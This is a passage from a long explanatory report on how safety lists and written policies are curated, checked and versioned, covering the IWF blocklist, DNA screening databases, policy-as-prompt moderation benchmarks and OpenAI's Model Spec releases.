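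After Wikipedia complained, the IWF reviewed the decision with police officers, who confirmed the original assessment. The board still removed the page from the blocklist on 9 December. In a statement reprinted in *Internet Watch Foundation U-Turns on Wikipedia Block* (MarkJ, 2008), it cited how long the image had existed and how widely available it was. The board also promised not to list further copies hosted abroad.

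Whether the entry was an error depends on what the list is for. The analysts had applied the legal test as the police understood it. The board decided that the listing had done more harm than good, since the controversy had made people more likely to see the image. Out-Law News' *Why the IWF was wrong to lift its ban* called the removal the mistake. If legality alone decides what belongs on the list, that editorial has a point, because the image's legal status had not changed.

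The IWF has since published more detailed rules. In *URL List Policy and Blocking Good Practice*, it tells providers to block as close to the individual page as possible, and to block an entire site only if analysts have assessed all of it as criminal. It also strongly recommends a notice that names the IWF and links to the appeals page. In 2008 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had asked for an end to false or misleading error messages. Providers still choose their own blocking method.

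IWF's *Complaints* sets out the current appeal process. A senior member of staff who took no part in the original decision reassesses the content. If the listing has caused, or seems likely to cause, a significant risk, the IWF temporarily removes the address during the reassessment. If the appellant is still dissatisfied, a police agency reviews the content, and a tribunal can then issue a final decision with written reasons. The deadlines allow a little over three months from the notice of appeal to the tribunal's decision, whereas Wikipedia got its page back within a week.

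Decisions about what to list also matter more than they did in 2008, when providers blocked listed pages under a voluntary commitment. Ofcom's codes under the Online Safety Act now recommend that certain platforms detect and remove content matching listed addresses of child abuse material. In November 2025, Ofcom also signed a new memorandum with the IWF on how the foundation can assist the regulator (Ofcom, 2026).

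### Secret lists and the errors in them

The case for secrecy is strong for some lists. A public list of web pages containing child abuse material would be a directory for people looking for it. But secrecy also protects mistakes, and the argument runs as follows:

1. Publishing certain lists would spread the harm that they exist to prevent, so their curators keep them private.
2. Outsiders can't check entries that they can't see.
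3. A wrong entry therefore stays until the curator finds it or it affects someone who notices and complains.

The Wikipedia case fits the third step. Editors noticed within days because the block disrupted one of the world's most popular websites. The owner of an obscure page might notice only a drop in visitors.

NCMEC commissioned an unusually thorough audit of its hash list. Concentrix (2024), a company that provides content moderators, checked all 538,922 images and videos on the list against the federal definition, with two independent reviews of each. It found 59 exceptions, or about one in 9,000. Fifty-five did not meet the definition, including five that were cartoons or anime. Two were damaged videos, and in the other two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

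The audit is good evidence that flagrant errors are rare on that list, but weaker evidence about borderline cases. Nine moderators carried out more than a million reviews in eight weeks, spending only 40 to 65% of their working time on them. Assuming eight-hour days, that leaves roughly four to six seconds per review, although most of the files were videos. The audit also did not measure how often platforms' software wrongly matches innocent images to correct entries.

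The IWF uses periodic inspections instead. Its *Hotline audit* describes one by four inspectors under Sir Mark Hedley, a retired High Court judge. They checked whether decisions about active web addresses and hashes were consistent and looked at how staff handled complaints. The IWF's summary quotes an inspector praising the organisation's professionalism and leadership but gives no error rate.

Tiered access lets more people examine a list without making it public. The IWF, for example, allows safety technology companies to compute their own types of hash from its images inside a secure environment. The weakness is that access tends to go to people who want to block content, not to those whose content they block.

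Still, subscribers can find errors that nobody else can, because they see the content that matches. Ofcom's draft code for intimate images would require a platform to review content the first time it matched a hash that nobody had verified. If the platform determined that the hash was wrong, it would also have to take reasonable steps to get the hash removed from the database. With perceptual matching, the platform could draw that conclusion from the matched content only if it had reason to believe that the two hashes were identical. Otherwise, a false match like the unrelated photograph in the example above could lead someone to delete a correct entry. In September 2026 Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on platforms' use of hash matching for these images, according to *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026).

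Independent appeals protect only people who know that an entry has affected them, which someone who sees a generic error page may not. The IWF recommends a blocking notice but does not require one. Open Rights Group's *Informal Censorship* criticises the IWF for not publishing its appeal findings and for giving too little information about the number of appeals and the reasons for its decisions. Publishing anonymised decisions would let outsiders study the reasoning without seeing the list, and it is hard to see what harm that would do.

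### DNA sequences of concern

Companies that make DNA to order check orders against databases of sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. When an order matches, the supplier normally checks the customer, who may have a legitimate use for the sequence. In *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026) want developers to add similar screening to AI tools for biological design, large language models and AI agents.

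Besides the secrecy problem, curators of these lists face disagreement over what belongs on them. Guidance from the US health department in 2023 mainly covered sequences whose best match is a federally regulated organism or toxin, unless they also occur in an unregulated one. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025) points out that many sequences unique to regulated organisms are harmless, while some hazardous ones come from unregulated organisms. The guidance often leaves the decision to the supplier, and *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* explains that a supplier that misjudges the risk may break the rules or lose customers.

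Alexanian and colleagues, who include staff of DNA suppliers and screening companies, measured how far four existing tools agree by running about 1.1 million sequences through them. The tools agreed on 80.5%, disagreed on 4.4%, and had too little evidence to classify the rest. The 80.5% figure is somewhat generous because the test included many sequences from harmless relatives of dangerous organisms, and the team counted a sequence as agreed if one tool flagged it and none of the others cleared it. For sequences from the regulated organisms and toxins themselves, agreement was 52.8%.

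The team belongs to a consortium that is writing a common definition. Any member can point out a gap. A formal proposal must cite scientific literature and win rough consensus before a confirming poll. Members made 23 proposals before the first release in September 2025 and eventually accepted 22. Applying the new rules cut disputed sequences by 44.3% for regulated viruses but by only 10.7% overall, because the members had worked mostly on viruses that could cause pandemics. The participating companies then updated their tools to match.

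Godbold, Ternus and colleagues, in *Innocent Until Proven Guilty*, argue for a stricter test that would list only sequences with demonstrated pathogenic function. One reason to consider this, from Alexanian and colleagues, is that even in very dangerous bacteria, most genes have little or nothing to do with the danger. Flagging them all would force suppliers to investigate researchers who study ordinary cell machinery.

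The objection is that a lack of experiments doesn't show that a gene is safe. Alexanian and colleagues reply that people would generally struggle to misuse such a poorly understood gene. That seems reasonable for now, though it will become less reassuring as scientists get better at predicting what genes do. A test based on function could also lengthen the list by adding harmful sequences from unregulated organisms. EBRC (2025) has called for the official definition to move beyond lists of regulated organisms within 18 months. Any list of known agents can miss novel designs, a concern that the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) raises about DNA designed with AI.

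Participants in EBRC's workshops could not agree on who should have authority over a shared database, who should pay for it, or how widely to share it. On 5 November 2026 the White House settled the question of authority for federally funded research. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. Sheng Lin-Gibson of NIST was among the scientists who joined Godbold in arguing for the demonstrated-function test, but the agency has not yet written its standards.

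Under the policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the genetic code, with a tool that NIST has verified;
- verify their customers;
- report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

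Benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified tool has not authorised. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, and NIST's work depends on whether funding is available.

NIST will also test screening tools and suppliers, which offers a way to check secret lists by their results. In an earlier trial, described in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025) sent developers sequences without revealing how NIST had classified them. Every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences that NIST considered of concern. But the trial measured agreement with NIST's reading of the guidance, so a harmful sequence that NIST had classified as safe would have counted against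 any tool that flagged it.

Publishing detailed results for each supplier could show malicious buyers where screening is weak. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad and colleagues (2026) want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. They also want disclosures to make it hard for a malicious buyer to tell which suppliers might let an order through. Certification could meet both aims if NIST published which suppliers had passed but kept the sequences they missed confidential. Outsiders would then have to trust NIST's choice of test sequences, so independent scientists with restricted access would need to review it.

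## Moderation policies that a model reads at run time

Software can match a hash or a DNA sequence against a list without interpreting it, but applying most social media rules requires judging what a post means, such as whether it is an attack or a joke. Platforms therefore write their policies in ordinary language, which a moderator or a model has to interpret. They also rewrite those policies often, which is the main reason for giving a model the text instead of training the rules into it.

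### How often platforms rewrite their rules

Meta's change log for its hate speech policy listed 25 dated versions from May 2018 to February 2024, about one every three months. The pace varied, with eight versions in 2020 and one in 2023. The dates don't show how much changed each time, so some versions may have been minor edits.

Outside researchers keep their own records of platform policies. The Platform Governance Archive collects community guidelines, terms of service and privacy policies from 18 platforms and updates them daily, according to *Platform Governance Archive v2*, an announcement from the German internet research institute HIIG. It now also covers generative AI services. Another project, Open Terms Archive, publishes dated notes on individual changes. In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it recorded a new Twitter ban on publishing about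 prisoners of war and a Facebook rule against states denying the use of violence in an invasion.

In *All Change No Fix*, the campaign group Decode Democracy counted 321 policy changes at nine platforms between August 2019 and January 2021, or about 18 a month. Only some of these were changes to moderation rules, because the count covers data policies and product features too. The period also included a US presidential election and the first year of the pandemic, when platforms had unusual reasons to act.

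On Reddit, where volunteers write the rules for each community, big changes tend to be rewrites. *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026) tracks these rulebooks from 2011 to 2023 and sorts their rules into categories. It counts a rulebook as replaced when the Jaccard distance between two consecutive snapshots, *A* and *B*, is more than one half:

1 − |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*| > 0.5

Suppose a community with rules on spam, harassment and spoilers drops the last two and adds one on politics. The two snapshots of its rules share one category out of four, so the distance between them is 0.75 and the change counts as a replacement. The 2,691 replacements made up 57% of the large shocks to rulebooks. After a replacement, posts that people labelled under the old rules may be of little use for training a model on the new ones.

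### One clause in Meta's 2025 revision

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote its hate speech policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and renamed it "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025) reviewed the changes for Open Terms Archive in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*. Meta dropped several bans, including those on comparing people to filth or disease, and began explicitly allowing some content, such as allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. It also deleted the statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion".

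Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the old restrictions on topics like immigration and gender were "out of touch with mainstream discourse", and he also named recent elections as a catalyst, according to Fortune (2025). Kate Klonick, a law professor who studies content moderation, called the revision "open political capture" in an interview for The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025). In her view, setting such rules had always been political, and the new ones were no more neutral than the old.

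In January 2025, Meta began allowing calls to exclude people from "spaces commonly limited by sex or gender", such as restrooms, sports leagues, support groups and certain schools. It had previously prohibited such calls.

This public text is only a summary. The Independent explained at the time that Meta's moderators enforce far more detailed rules, which the company usually keeps secret. Looking only at the lines Meta deleted from the summary can also make banned content appear permitted. Schneider lists comparing Black people to farm equipment as newly permitted, but The Independent noticed that Meta had put that ban back under a different bullet point.

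The Intercept obtained some of Meta's internal training material, which shows hypothetical posts marked "Allow" or "Remove". One post that Meta now allowed used a slur for transgender people and demanded that they get out of "my school", under a photograph of high school students. Allowing it seems to depend on both the new permission for calls for exclusion and a separate decision to stop treating the word as a designated slur, so someone who had read only the exclusion clause could not have predicted it.

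Meta also mislabeled an example in the training material, marking "Allow" on a remark that used the same slur under a photograph of a 17-year-old girl. After The Intercept published its article, a spokesperson said the company had meant this as an example of content to remove.

The exclusion rule also came up in two cases before the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes* describes the two videos. In one, a woman confronts a transgender woman in a bathroom and asks why she should be allowed to use it. The other shows a transgender girl winning a race, with a caption that names her and calls her a boy. In *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), Meta says it left both videos up because neither post explicitly called for exclusion, and it also mentions their newsworthiness.

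The Board had taken up the cases in August 2024, before the revision, so it considered both versions of the policy. In April 2025 it upheld Meta's decisions. According to Newstalk ZB's *Anti-trans posts pass muster under Meta's new hate speech rules*, the Board found that the posts violated neither version, because they did not directly attack people for their gender identity. A minority thought the posts would have broken the old rules. On the majority's reading, the revision made no difference to either post. The members disagreed about whether the posts counted as attacks, and a model that reads the same policy also has to classify posts as attacks or not.

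The Oversight Board also objected to Meta's use of the word "transgenderism" in the new policy, arguing that rules need neutral wording to be legitimate.

### Training on labels and reading the policy

Suppose that in 2024 a platform with Meta's old rules had trained a classifier to find hateful posts. Its staff would have labelled thousands of examples under the policy, marking calls to keep transgender women out of women's restrooms for removal. The classifier would have learned patterns that separate posts marked for removal from the rest. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". If the platform then adopted the new exclusion clause, it would have to relabel the affected examples and retrain the classifier, whereas with policy-as-prompt it could edit a sentence.

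In *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025), Palla, Redondo García and colleagues at Spotify point out that relabelling old data is often impractical. But they also see an advantage in labelled data, because individual annotators' mistakes tend to average out over thousands of examples. Mistakes in a policy prompt don't average out this way, so one badly worded sentence can affect every decision that depends on it.

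An early system, described in *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering* (Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2023), combined the two approaches. The team broke a policy into themes and put each theme to a language model as a yes-or-no question. Separate logic then combined the answers into a verdict. When the policy changed, the team could change the questions. They tested the method on two private datasets, one for hate speech and one for commercial spam. With precision held at 95%, it found more violations than the alternatives they tested.

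General-purpose models could soon read a whole policy at once, but Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, judged them too slow and expensive for live moderation. Dave Willner had led trust and safety at OpenAI, and Samidh Chakrabarti had led Facebook's civic integrity team. They hoped for a new generation of models specialised in interpreting policies.

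### gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model of roughly that kind, in two sizes that anyone can download and modify. It takes a policy and the content to judge, such as a single message or a whole chat, and produces a verdict with its reasoning. The developer writes the policy and decides what to do with the verdict. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, or a review site to find fake reviews.

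The model is an open version of an approach OpenAI developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by giving it policies and content to label, and rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts. This was meant to teach it how to apply a policy, so that staff could later supply a different one. Training presumably also put the experts' habits of interpretation into the weights. If the experts tended to read "attack" narrowly, the model may do the same under a policy whose author meant it broadly.

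Running a reasoning model on all content would be slow and expensive. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might be relevant, and its reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, examines only that content. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait and OpenAI can still intervene afterwards. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, it checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time.

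This arrangement limits what a policy edit can do by itself, because the small classifiers are conventional ones that don't read the policy. If OpenAI extended its biology policy to a topic the classifiers had not learned to recognise, Safety Reasoner might never receive the content the new wording was meant to cover.

OpenAI often starts a new product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. It says this takes less time than retraining a classifier. But safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

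In OpenAI's own test, the models received several policies at once and got credit for an item only if they classified it correctly under all of them. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard beat gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI found surprising given how small they are. On ToxicChat, a public set of user queries to a chatbot, they did slightly worse than gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI also says that the gpt-oss-safeguard models take a lot of time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate. A platform with a stable rule and plenty of data may therefore do better with a trained classifier.

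### The argument for keeping rules outside the model

The case for policy-as-prompt depends on three claims:

- Rules change faster than a team can relabel its data and retrain a classifier.
- A model that receives a policy will apply what it says.
- People can inspect a written policy, whereas nobody can read a rule in a model's weights.

If all three are true, a platform should keep its rules in a document and give that document to the model.

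Meta's log is fairly weak support for the claim about speed, because a large company could probably retrain a classifier every three months if it had to. The claim is more convincing for sudden events such as an invasion, for new harms that nobody has collected examples of, and for cases where one model has to serve many sets of rules. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a multilingual safety test using rules extracted from 17 regulatory sources in 13 jurisdictions. Training a separate classifier for each would be a lot of work even if the rules never changed.

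People can inspect a written policy. The Oversight Board could object to the word "transgenderism" because it could read it, which would hardly have been possible if the policy had existed only in a model's weights. But only people who can see the text the model receives get this benefit. If a platform published a summary and gave its model a longer, secret version, outsiders would know about as much as they now know about Meta's internal rules. Even people who can read the prompt can't be sure how the model will apply it. Palla and colleagues note that when a decision is wrong, it can be hard to tell whether the cause was the wording, the model's interpretation or both.

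That leaves the claim that a model applies the text it receives. Researchers have tested this in several ways, and the results are mixed.

### Small changes of wording

Palla and colleagues tested whether a model's decisions depend on a policy's phrasing. Moderators at a music platform helped them label 2,115 short playlist requests from users. The study reports results for six categories, including hate, self-harm and "not violating". The researchers gave the policies to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and had it choose a category for each request. They then rewrote the policies with different punctuation, with bullet points and sections, in fewer words, in more words, and in plain language for human annotators, aiming to keep the meaning nearly the same. They ran each version five times.

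Accuracy was highest with the version that used bullet points and sections, and lowest with the wordy one. Accuracy also varied depending on whether the same policy was written in plain text, XML, YAML or JSON. In a separate test, adding facts and examples to the policies improved average accuracy, though not evenly across categories. It seems that adding text to a policy helped only when the text contained new information.

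The comparison of the repunctuated and concise versions may be more troubling. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 78.90% and 78.97%, yet the model made different decisions on some of the same texts. Two prompts that each get 79 out of 100 posts right could disagree on as many as 42 of them if their mistakes never overlap. A team that compared only overall accuracy would conclude that the edit had changed nothing, while some users would find the platform removing posts it used to allow.

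The researchers chose the model and prompts, and neither represents any platform's live system. Stronger models may be less sensitive to punctuation, so the size of the effect is probably out of date. Any team can still repeat the method by running the old and new wording on the same posts and counting how many decisions change.

### Unfamiliar policies

For a harder test, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, used 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, in ten areas such as privacy and fraud. The model under test had to read a conversation and a policy and list every rule that the conversation violated. Each conversation came with three policies of increasing difficulty:

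1. The first had about 16 separate rules. Some dealt with the same topic as the conversation but did not apply to it.
2. The next had about 29 rules, including exceptions that could excuse a violation and conditions that could create one.
3. The last had about 33 rules of the same kinds, rewritten in the terms of a fictional framework, so that the model could not rely on what it already knew about safety policies.

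A model got credit only if it identified the exact set of violated rules. The researchers also tried a simpler version in which the model judged one rule at a time and was given the relevant parts of the policy already organised.

| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
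| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These scores understate how well the models judge individual rules, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If a model judged each of *n* rules correctly with probability *q*, and its mistakes were independent, it would get the exact set with probability *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. With 33 rules, a score of 12.9% corresponds to a *q* of about 94%. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, so this is only a rough estimate. A platform that only needs to decide whether to block a conversation can tolerate some errors in the list of broken rules. The full list matters more when the penalty depends on the rule, or when a user asks which one they broke.

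The middle column is the most relevant to ordinary policy changes, because platforms often add exceptions to their rules but few will rewrite them in invented terms. Meta, for example, permits allegations of mental illness under a policy that otherwise prohibits many kinds of insult. Its internal guidance allows "Trans people are mentally ill" but calls for removing "Lesbians are so stupid". When gpt-oss-safeguard had to read the whole document for a policy with added exceptions, it almost never found the exact set of violated rules.

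GPT-5.5 did much better with one rule at a time, so a large part of its difficulty seems to come from combining rules. But judging each rule separately means that a policy of 29 rules needs 29 judgments for every conversation, and someone has to work out beforehand which parts of the policy belong together. More reasoning also helped the model, mainly on the two harder levels.

The models made some typical mistakes. They reacted to a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was rejecting the idea. They applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. Under the fictional policies, GPT-5.5 sometimes reported a conditional rule as violated when it should have used that rule to decide whether another one applied.

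AI models wrote SafePyramid's conversations and policies, and a majority vote among models determined the correct answers. Human experts checked a sample and agreed more than 90% of the time. Nobody measured how trained moderators would perform on the same task, so the results don't show that people would follow these policies more reliably. Human judgments vary on simpler tasks too. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, people's labels matched the official ones 81.6% of the time on average. AI companies have also released stronger models since SafePyramid appeared in June 2026.

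### The same behaviour under a different rule

A guard model could score well on many tests without using the policy, because most policies prohibit similar things. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) designed training and test data that make this harder. Their examples are records of AI agents at work, including the user's request, the agent's actions and the results. In some examples, they kept the record the same and changed a permission, threshold or exception in the policy, so an agent that emails a document might comply with one version and violate the other. In others, they kept the policy the same and changed what the agent did. They also reordered or renumbered the rules in some examples, which should not change the verdict.

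The resulting dataset, AdaptiveSafety, has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, with policies of up to 100 rules. The team used it to train guard models in three sizes, starting from Qwen3Guard-Gen, an existing guard with fixed safety categories. They trained it first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, giving full reward for naming exactly the violated rules and partial reward for a list that overlapped with the correct one.

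To see whether the skill carried over, the researchers also tested the models on DynaBench, a set of 543 examples that another group built around user-written rules. About half the examples in each test are violations, so a guard that approved everything would score about 50%.

| Guard | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard, 4B | 89.30% | 71.82% |
| AdaGuard, 8B | 89.50% | 76.80% |
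| DynaGuard, 8B | 64.10% | 80.11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.10% | 83.06% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 4B | 59.00% | 51.57% |

The 4B model (four billion parameters) scores more than 17 points lower on DynaBench than on its own team's test. DynaGuard, which DynaBench's creators trained, drops by 16 points when it takes the 4B team's test instead of DynaBench. Each guard does best on the kind of policy its developers had in mind. Feng and colleagues say their results do not establish that the model's performance transfers to kinds of policy it has never seen.

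DynaBench is also an imperfect test of safety. Zhang and colleagues criticize it for including rules such as "Never use emojis", which have more to do with following directions than with preventing harm.

Qwen3Guard-Gen received the policy with every example but still applied its own categories, and it caught only five of 267 violations on DynaBench. This result may be the most useful warning for a buyer, because it shows that giving a model a policy is not enough if the model has not been trained to use it.

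Even on AdaptiveSafety, the 4B model missed about 17% of the violations. Its overall accuracy also doesn't show how often it changed its verdict when the policy changed. A better basis for relying on a policy edit would be a stricter score that gives credit only when the model judges the same behaviour correctly under both versions of a rule.

These tests give some support to the idea that models apply the text they receive. The best models handle plain, separate rules fairly well, but exceptions and unfamiliar terms cause many more errors. Feng and colleagues advise deployers to test a guard on the policies they actually use and to keep a person involved in consequential decisions. Deployers should probably repeat that test after every significant edit and after changing the model, because a new model may apply the same text differently.

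### Who writes a policy prompt

In the older arrangement, policy staff wrote the rules, annotators applied them to examples, and engineers trained a classifier on the results. Annotators also tested the rules against hypothetical cases and told policy staff where the wording was unclear. With policy-as-prompt, a platform can skip annotation but may lose that feedback. Palla and colleagues expect that policy writers will need some knowledge of how models behave, and that engineers who improve prompts will increasingly influence what the policy means. They suggest that companies may eventually employ "AI policy translators" who understand both jobs.

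An engineer can change a policy without intending to. Suppose a prompt contains Meta's exclusion clause, and an engineer shortens its list of spaces to "restrooms and sports" because shorter prompts are cheaper to run. The model might then flag posts about who may join a women's support group, which the original wording allowed. In the terms used for drug databases, the integrator would have made a curator's decision, possibly without any policy staff noticing.

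The order of a policy's sections can affect how a model classifies a post. Willner and Chakrabarti found that models tend to check a post against each category in turn, so a post that fits two categories usually ends up in whichever comes first. They recommend putting common categories near the top and moving a category up if missing it would be especially harmful. Suppose a platform suspends people for hate speech but only warns them for harassment. If someone moved the hate speech section above the harassment section, some users would get suspensions where they used to get warnings, even though the policy's wording hadn't changed.

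They also advise defining every important term, using headings and bold type, and listing what a category excludes before what it includes. Their sample hate speech policy repeats nearly the same sentence many times, for protected and unprotected groups and for each type of threat. They admit that such documents are a burden to write and maintain, and that people may find them hard to read, which weakens one of the main arguments for written rules. A company could keep a readable version for people and a separate one for the model, but someone would have to keep the two consistent. Users, who may be entitled to notice of a rule change, would normally see only the readable version.

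Palla and colleagues also worry that companies will start to choose rules because models can apply them. A flat ban on a word is easier to enforce than a rule that lets members of a group use it about themselves. They compare the possible result to American television in the 1950s and 1960s, when standard broadcasting guidelines made local stations more alike. They don't give an example of a platform that has simplified its rules for this reason.

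They propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every edit to a prompt, who made it and why. They acknowledge that documenting each small change would take a lot of work. But in their experiment, two versions of a prompt with nearly the same meaning and the same accuracy led to different decisions, so it is hard to know in advance which edits are safe to leave out of the log.

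## Versions and the question of which rules were in force

An edit log like the one Palla and colleagues propose shows how a text has changed. To explain a particular decision, an investigator also has to know which version the system was using at the time. Suppose the Utah service renewed a patient's apixaban on Tuesday, First Databank issued a new release on Wednesday, and the patient had a serious bleed on Thursday. By then the database might contain a warning that the agent did not have when it renewed the prescription. The investigator could establish which release the agent used only if someone had recorded it beforehand.

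### What a usable record contains

A release is a dated, fixed edition of a safety artifact. To be of much use to an investigator, the record of a release needs:

- an identifier that always refers to the same text or data
- the date from which the release applies
- a list of changes that a person can read
- the name of whoever approved it
- an archive of earlier releases
- a way to go back to one of them

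Some names don't identify a specific model because what they refer to keeps changing. OpenAI's chat-latest, for example, gives developers whatever model ChatGPT's paying users currently have. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI moved that name to a new snapshot, a frozen copy of a model, on 24 November 2026. A developer whose logs contain only "chat-latest" would have to use the changelog to work out which model answered on a given day. Pinning avoids this by tying a system to one named release until someone deliberately changes it. OpenAI recommends its GPT-6.2 models rather than chat-latest for live products.

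A cryptographic hash is a stricter identifier, because any edit produces a new one. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI · Usage Policies* (2026), an entry in a third-party archive, includes a hash and a record number for OpenAI's usage policies. It gives 5 March 2026 as the date OpenAI last updated the document and 10 March as the date the archive first captured it. The stored copy is evidence of what the page contained on 10 March, but for the five days before that, a reader has to trust OpenAI's date.

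Three dates matter for any release. The publication date is when the curator makes it available, the effective date is when it is supposed to apply, and the adoption date is when a given system starts to use it. The White House's DNA screening policy of November 2026, for example, takes full effect in October 2027. A supplier might install a compliant screening tool early, in March 2027, or late, in December. Establishing what the supplier used at a given time requires the adoption date, because the effective date determines only what it should have used.

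### The Model Spec's releases

OpenAI published the first edition of its Model Spec in May 2024. These are the main releases up to October 2026:

| Release | Main changes |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | First edition, with objectives, rules and default behaviours |
| 12 February 2025 | Set out to cover every reason for refusing a request; placed in the public domain |
| 12 September 2025 | Created a separate top level of authority, called "root"; added rules for agents |
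| 27 October 2025 | Extended self-harm guidance to delusions and mania; added a section on protecting users' real-world relationships |
| 18 December 2025 | Added principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | Clarified guidance on teenagers and false premises; removed advice written for older models |
| 29 October 2026 | Reorganised the document around five values; retired most style guidance |

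The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* lists the default behaviours in the first edition, including "Don't try to change anyone's mind". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise the releases from September 2025 to August 2026.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a public repository on GitHub, a site where developers share code and track changes to it. The repository contains the Spec's source text, a sample of test prompts and, according to OpenAI, an archive of every version released since February 2025. The first edition is missing from the archive, so anyone comparing the first two has to find a copy elsewhere. OpenAI also said in February 2025 that it would stop writing a blog post for every update. Each dated edition has its own web address, which makes it easy to cite.

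The approval process is less visible. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can comment or propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final text. Dozens of people have contributed wording, and staff from research, engineering, policy, legal and other teams review it. Proposals typically come from public feedback, problems staff notice in testing, changes in safety policy, or new products. Before the February 2025 release, OpenAI also ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people from outside the company reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and it says early findings led to some changes.

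OpenAI says it involves so many people because nobody can keep all the intended behaviour, the training process and the consequences in mind. That is a fair argument for broad review, but the process gives the public no named approver for any particular change and no record of who objected. OpenAI could keep the group process and still name a responsible team beside each changelog entry.

OpenAI compares the Spec to a written constitution and argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". This is true of what the Spec contains, but OpenAI also says that the document leaves out some internal policy distinctions, which it could revise without changing any public edition.

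### One change of level

The October 2026 release moved a single section from one level of authority to another. This change shows why a reader needs a diff, a comparison that marks every difference between two texts.

The Model Spec gives each of its sections, and each message that a model receives, a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority. The October 2025 edition, from OpenAI (2025), defines five levels, from strongest to weakest:

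1. **Root** rules come only from the Spec and the detailed policies it contains. No message can override them.
2. **System** rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them between products or groups of users, for example by age.
3. **Developer** instructions come from companies that build on OpenAI's models. The Spec includes some defaults at this level, which developers can change.
4. **User** instructions come from the person using the product. The Spec's own user-level sections are defaults that a user or developer can override by explicit instruction.
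5. **Guidelines** are weaker defaults that context alone can override. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for instance, the guideline against swearing no longer applies.

The section is called "Control and communicate side effects", and side effects include deleted files, sent emails and money spent. Under it, the model should keep its actions proportionate to the task, prefer reversible steps and avoid unpleasant surprises. In October 2025 it was a root-level section. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a changelog line for the new edition: "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle."

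In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks an agent to unsubscribe them from newsletters and delete six months of promotional email. The recommended reply offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the old messages instead of deleting them. The developer of an email app might, however, tell the model to delete immediately, without offering alternatives. The 2025 edition did not allow that instruction to override the section, but the 2026 edition does.

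The practical effect of this change is uncertain. The older edition already let a user and an agent agree on acceptable side effects, so a user who clearly wanted permanent deletion could have had it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment from Anthropic's Claude Opus that it was not functional, given what users could already do. The change seems most likely to matter for people outside the conversation. Under the 2025 section, the model was supposed to limit disruption to non-users as well as users, and a developer could now try to waive that part, subject to the Spec's other rules on harm. A related rule is still at root level and requires the model to treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation.

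Someone who read only the short announcement would have missed the change of level. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces the company's notes, reports only that the update "revises guidance on controlling and communicating side effects". That wording could describe either a stricter or a looser rule.

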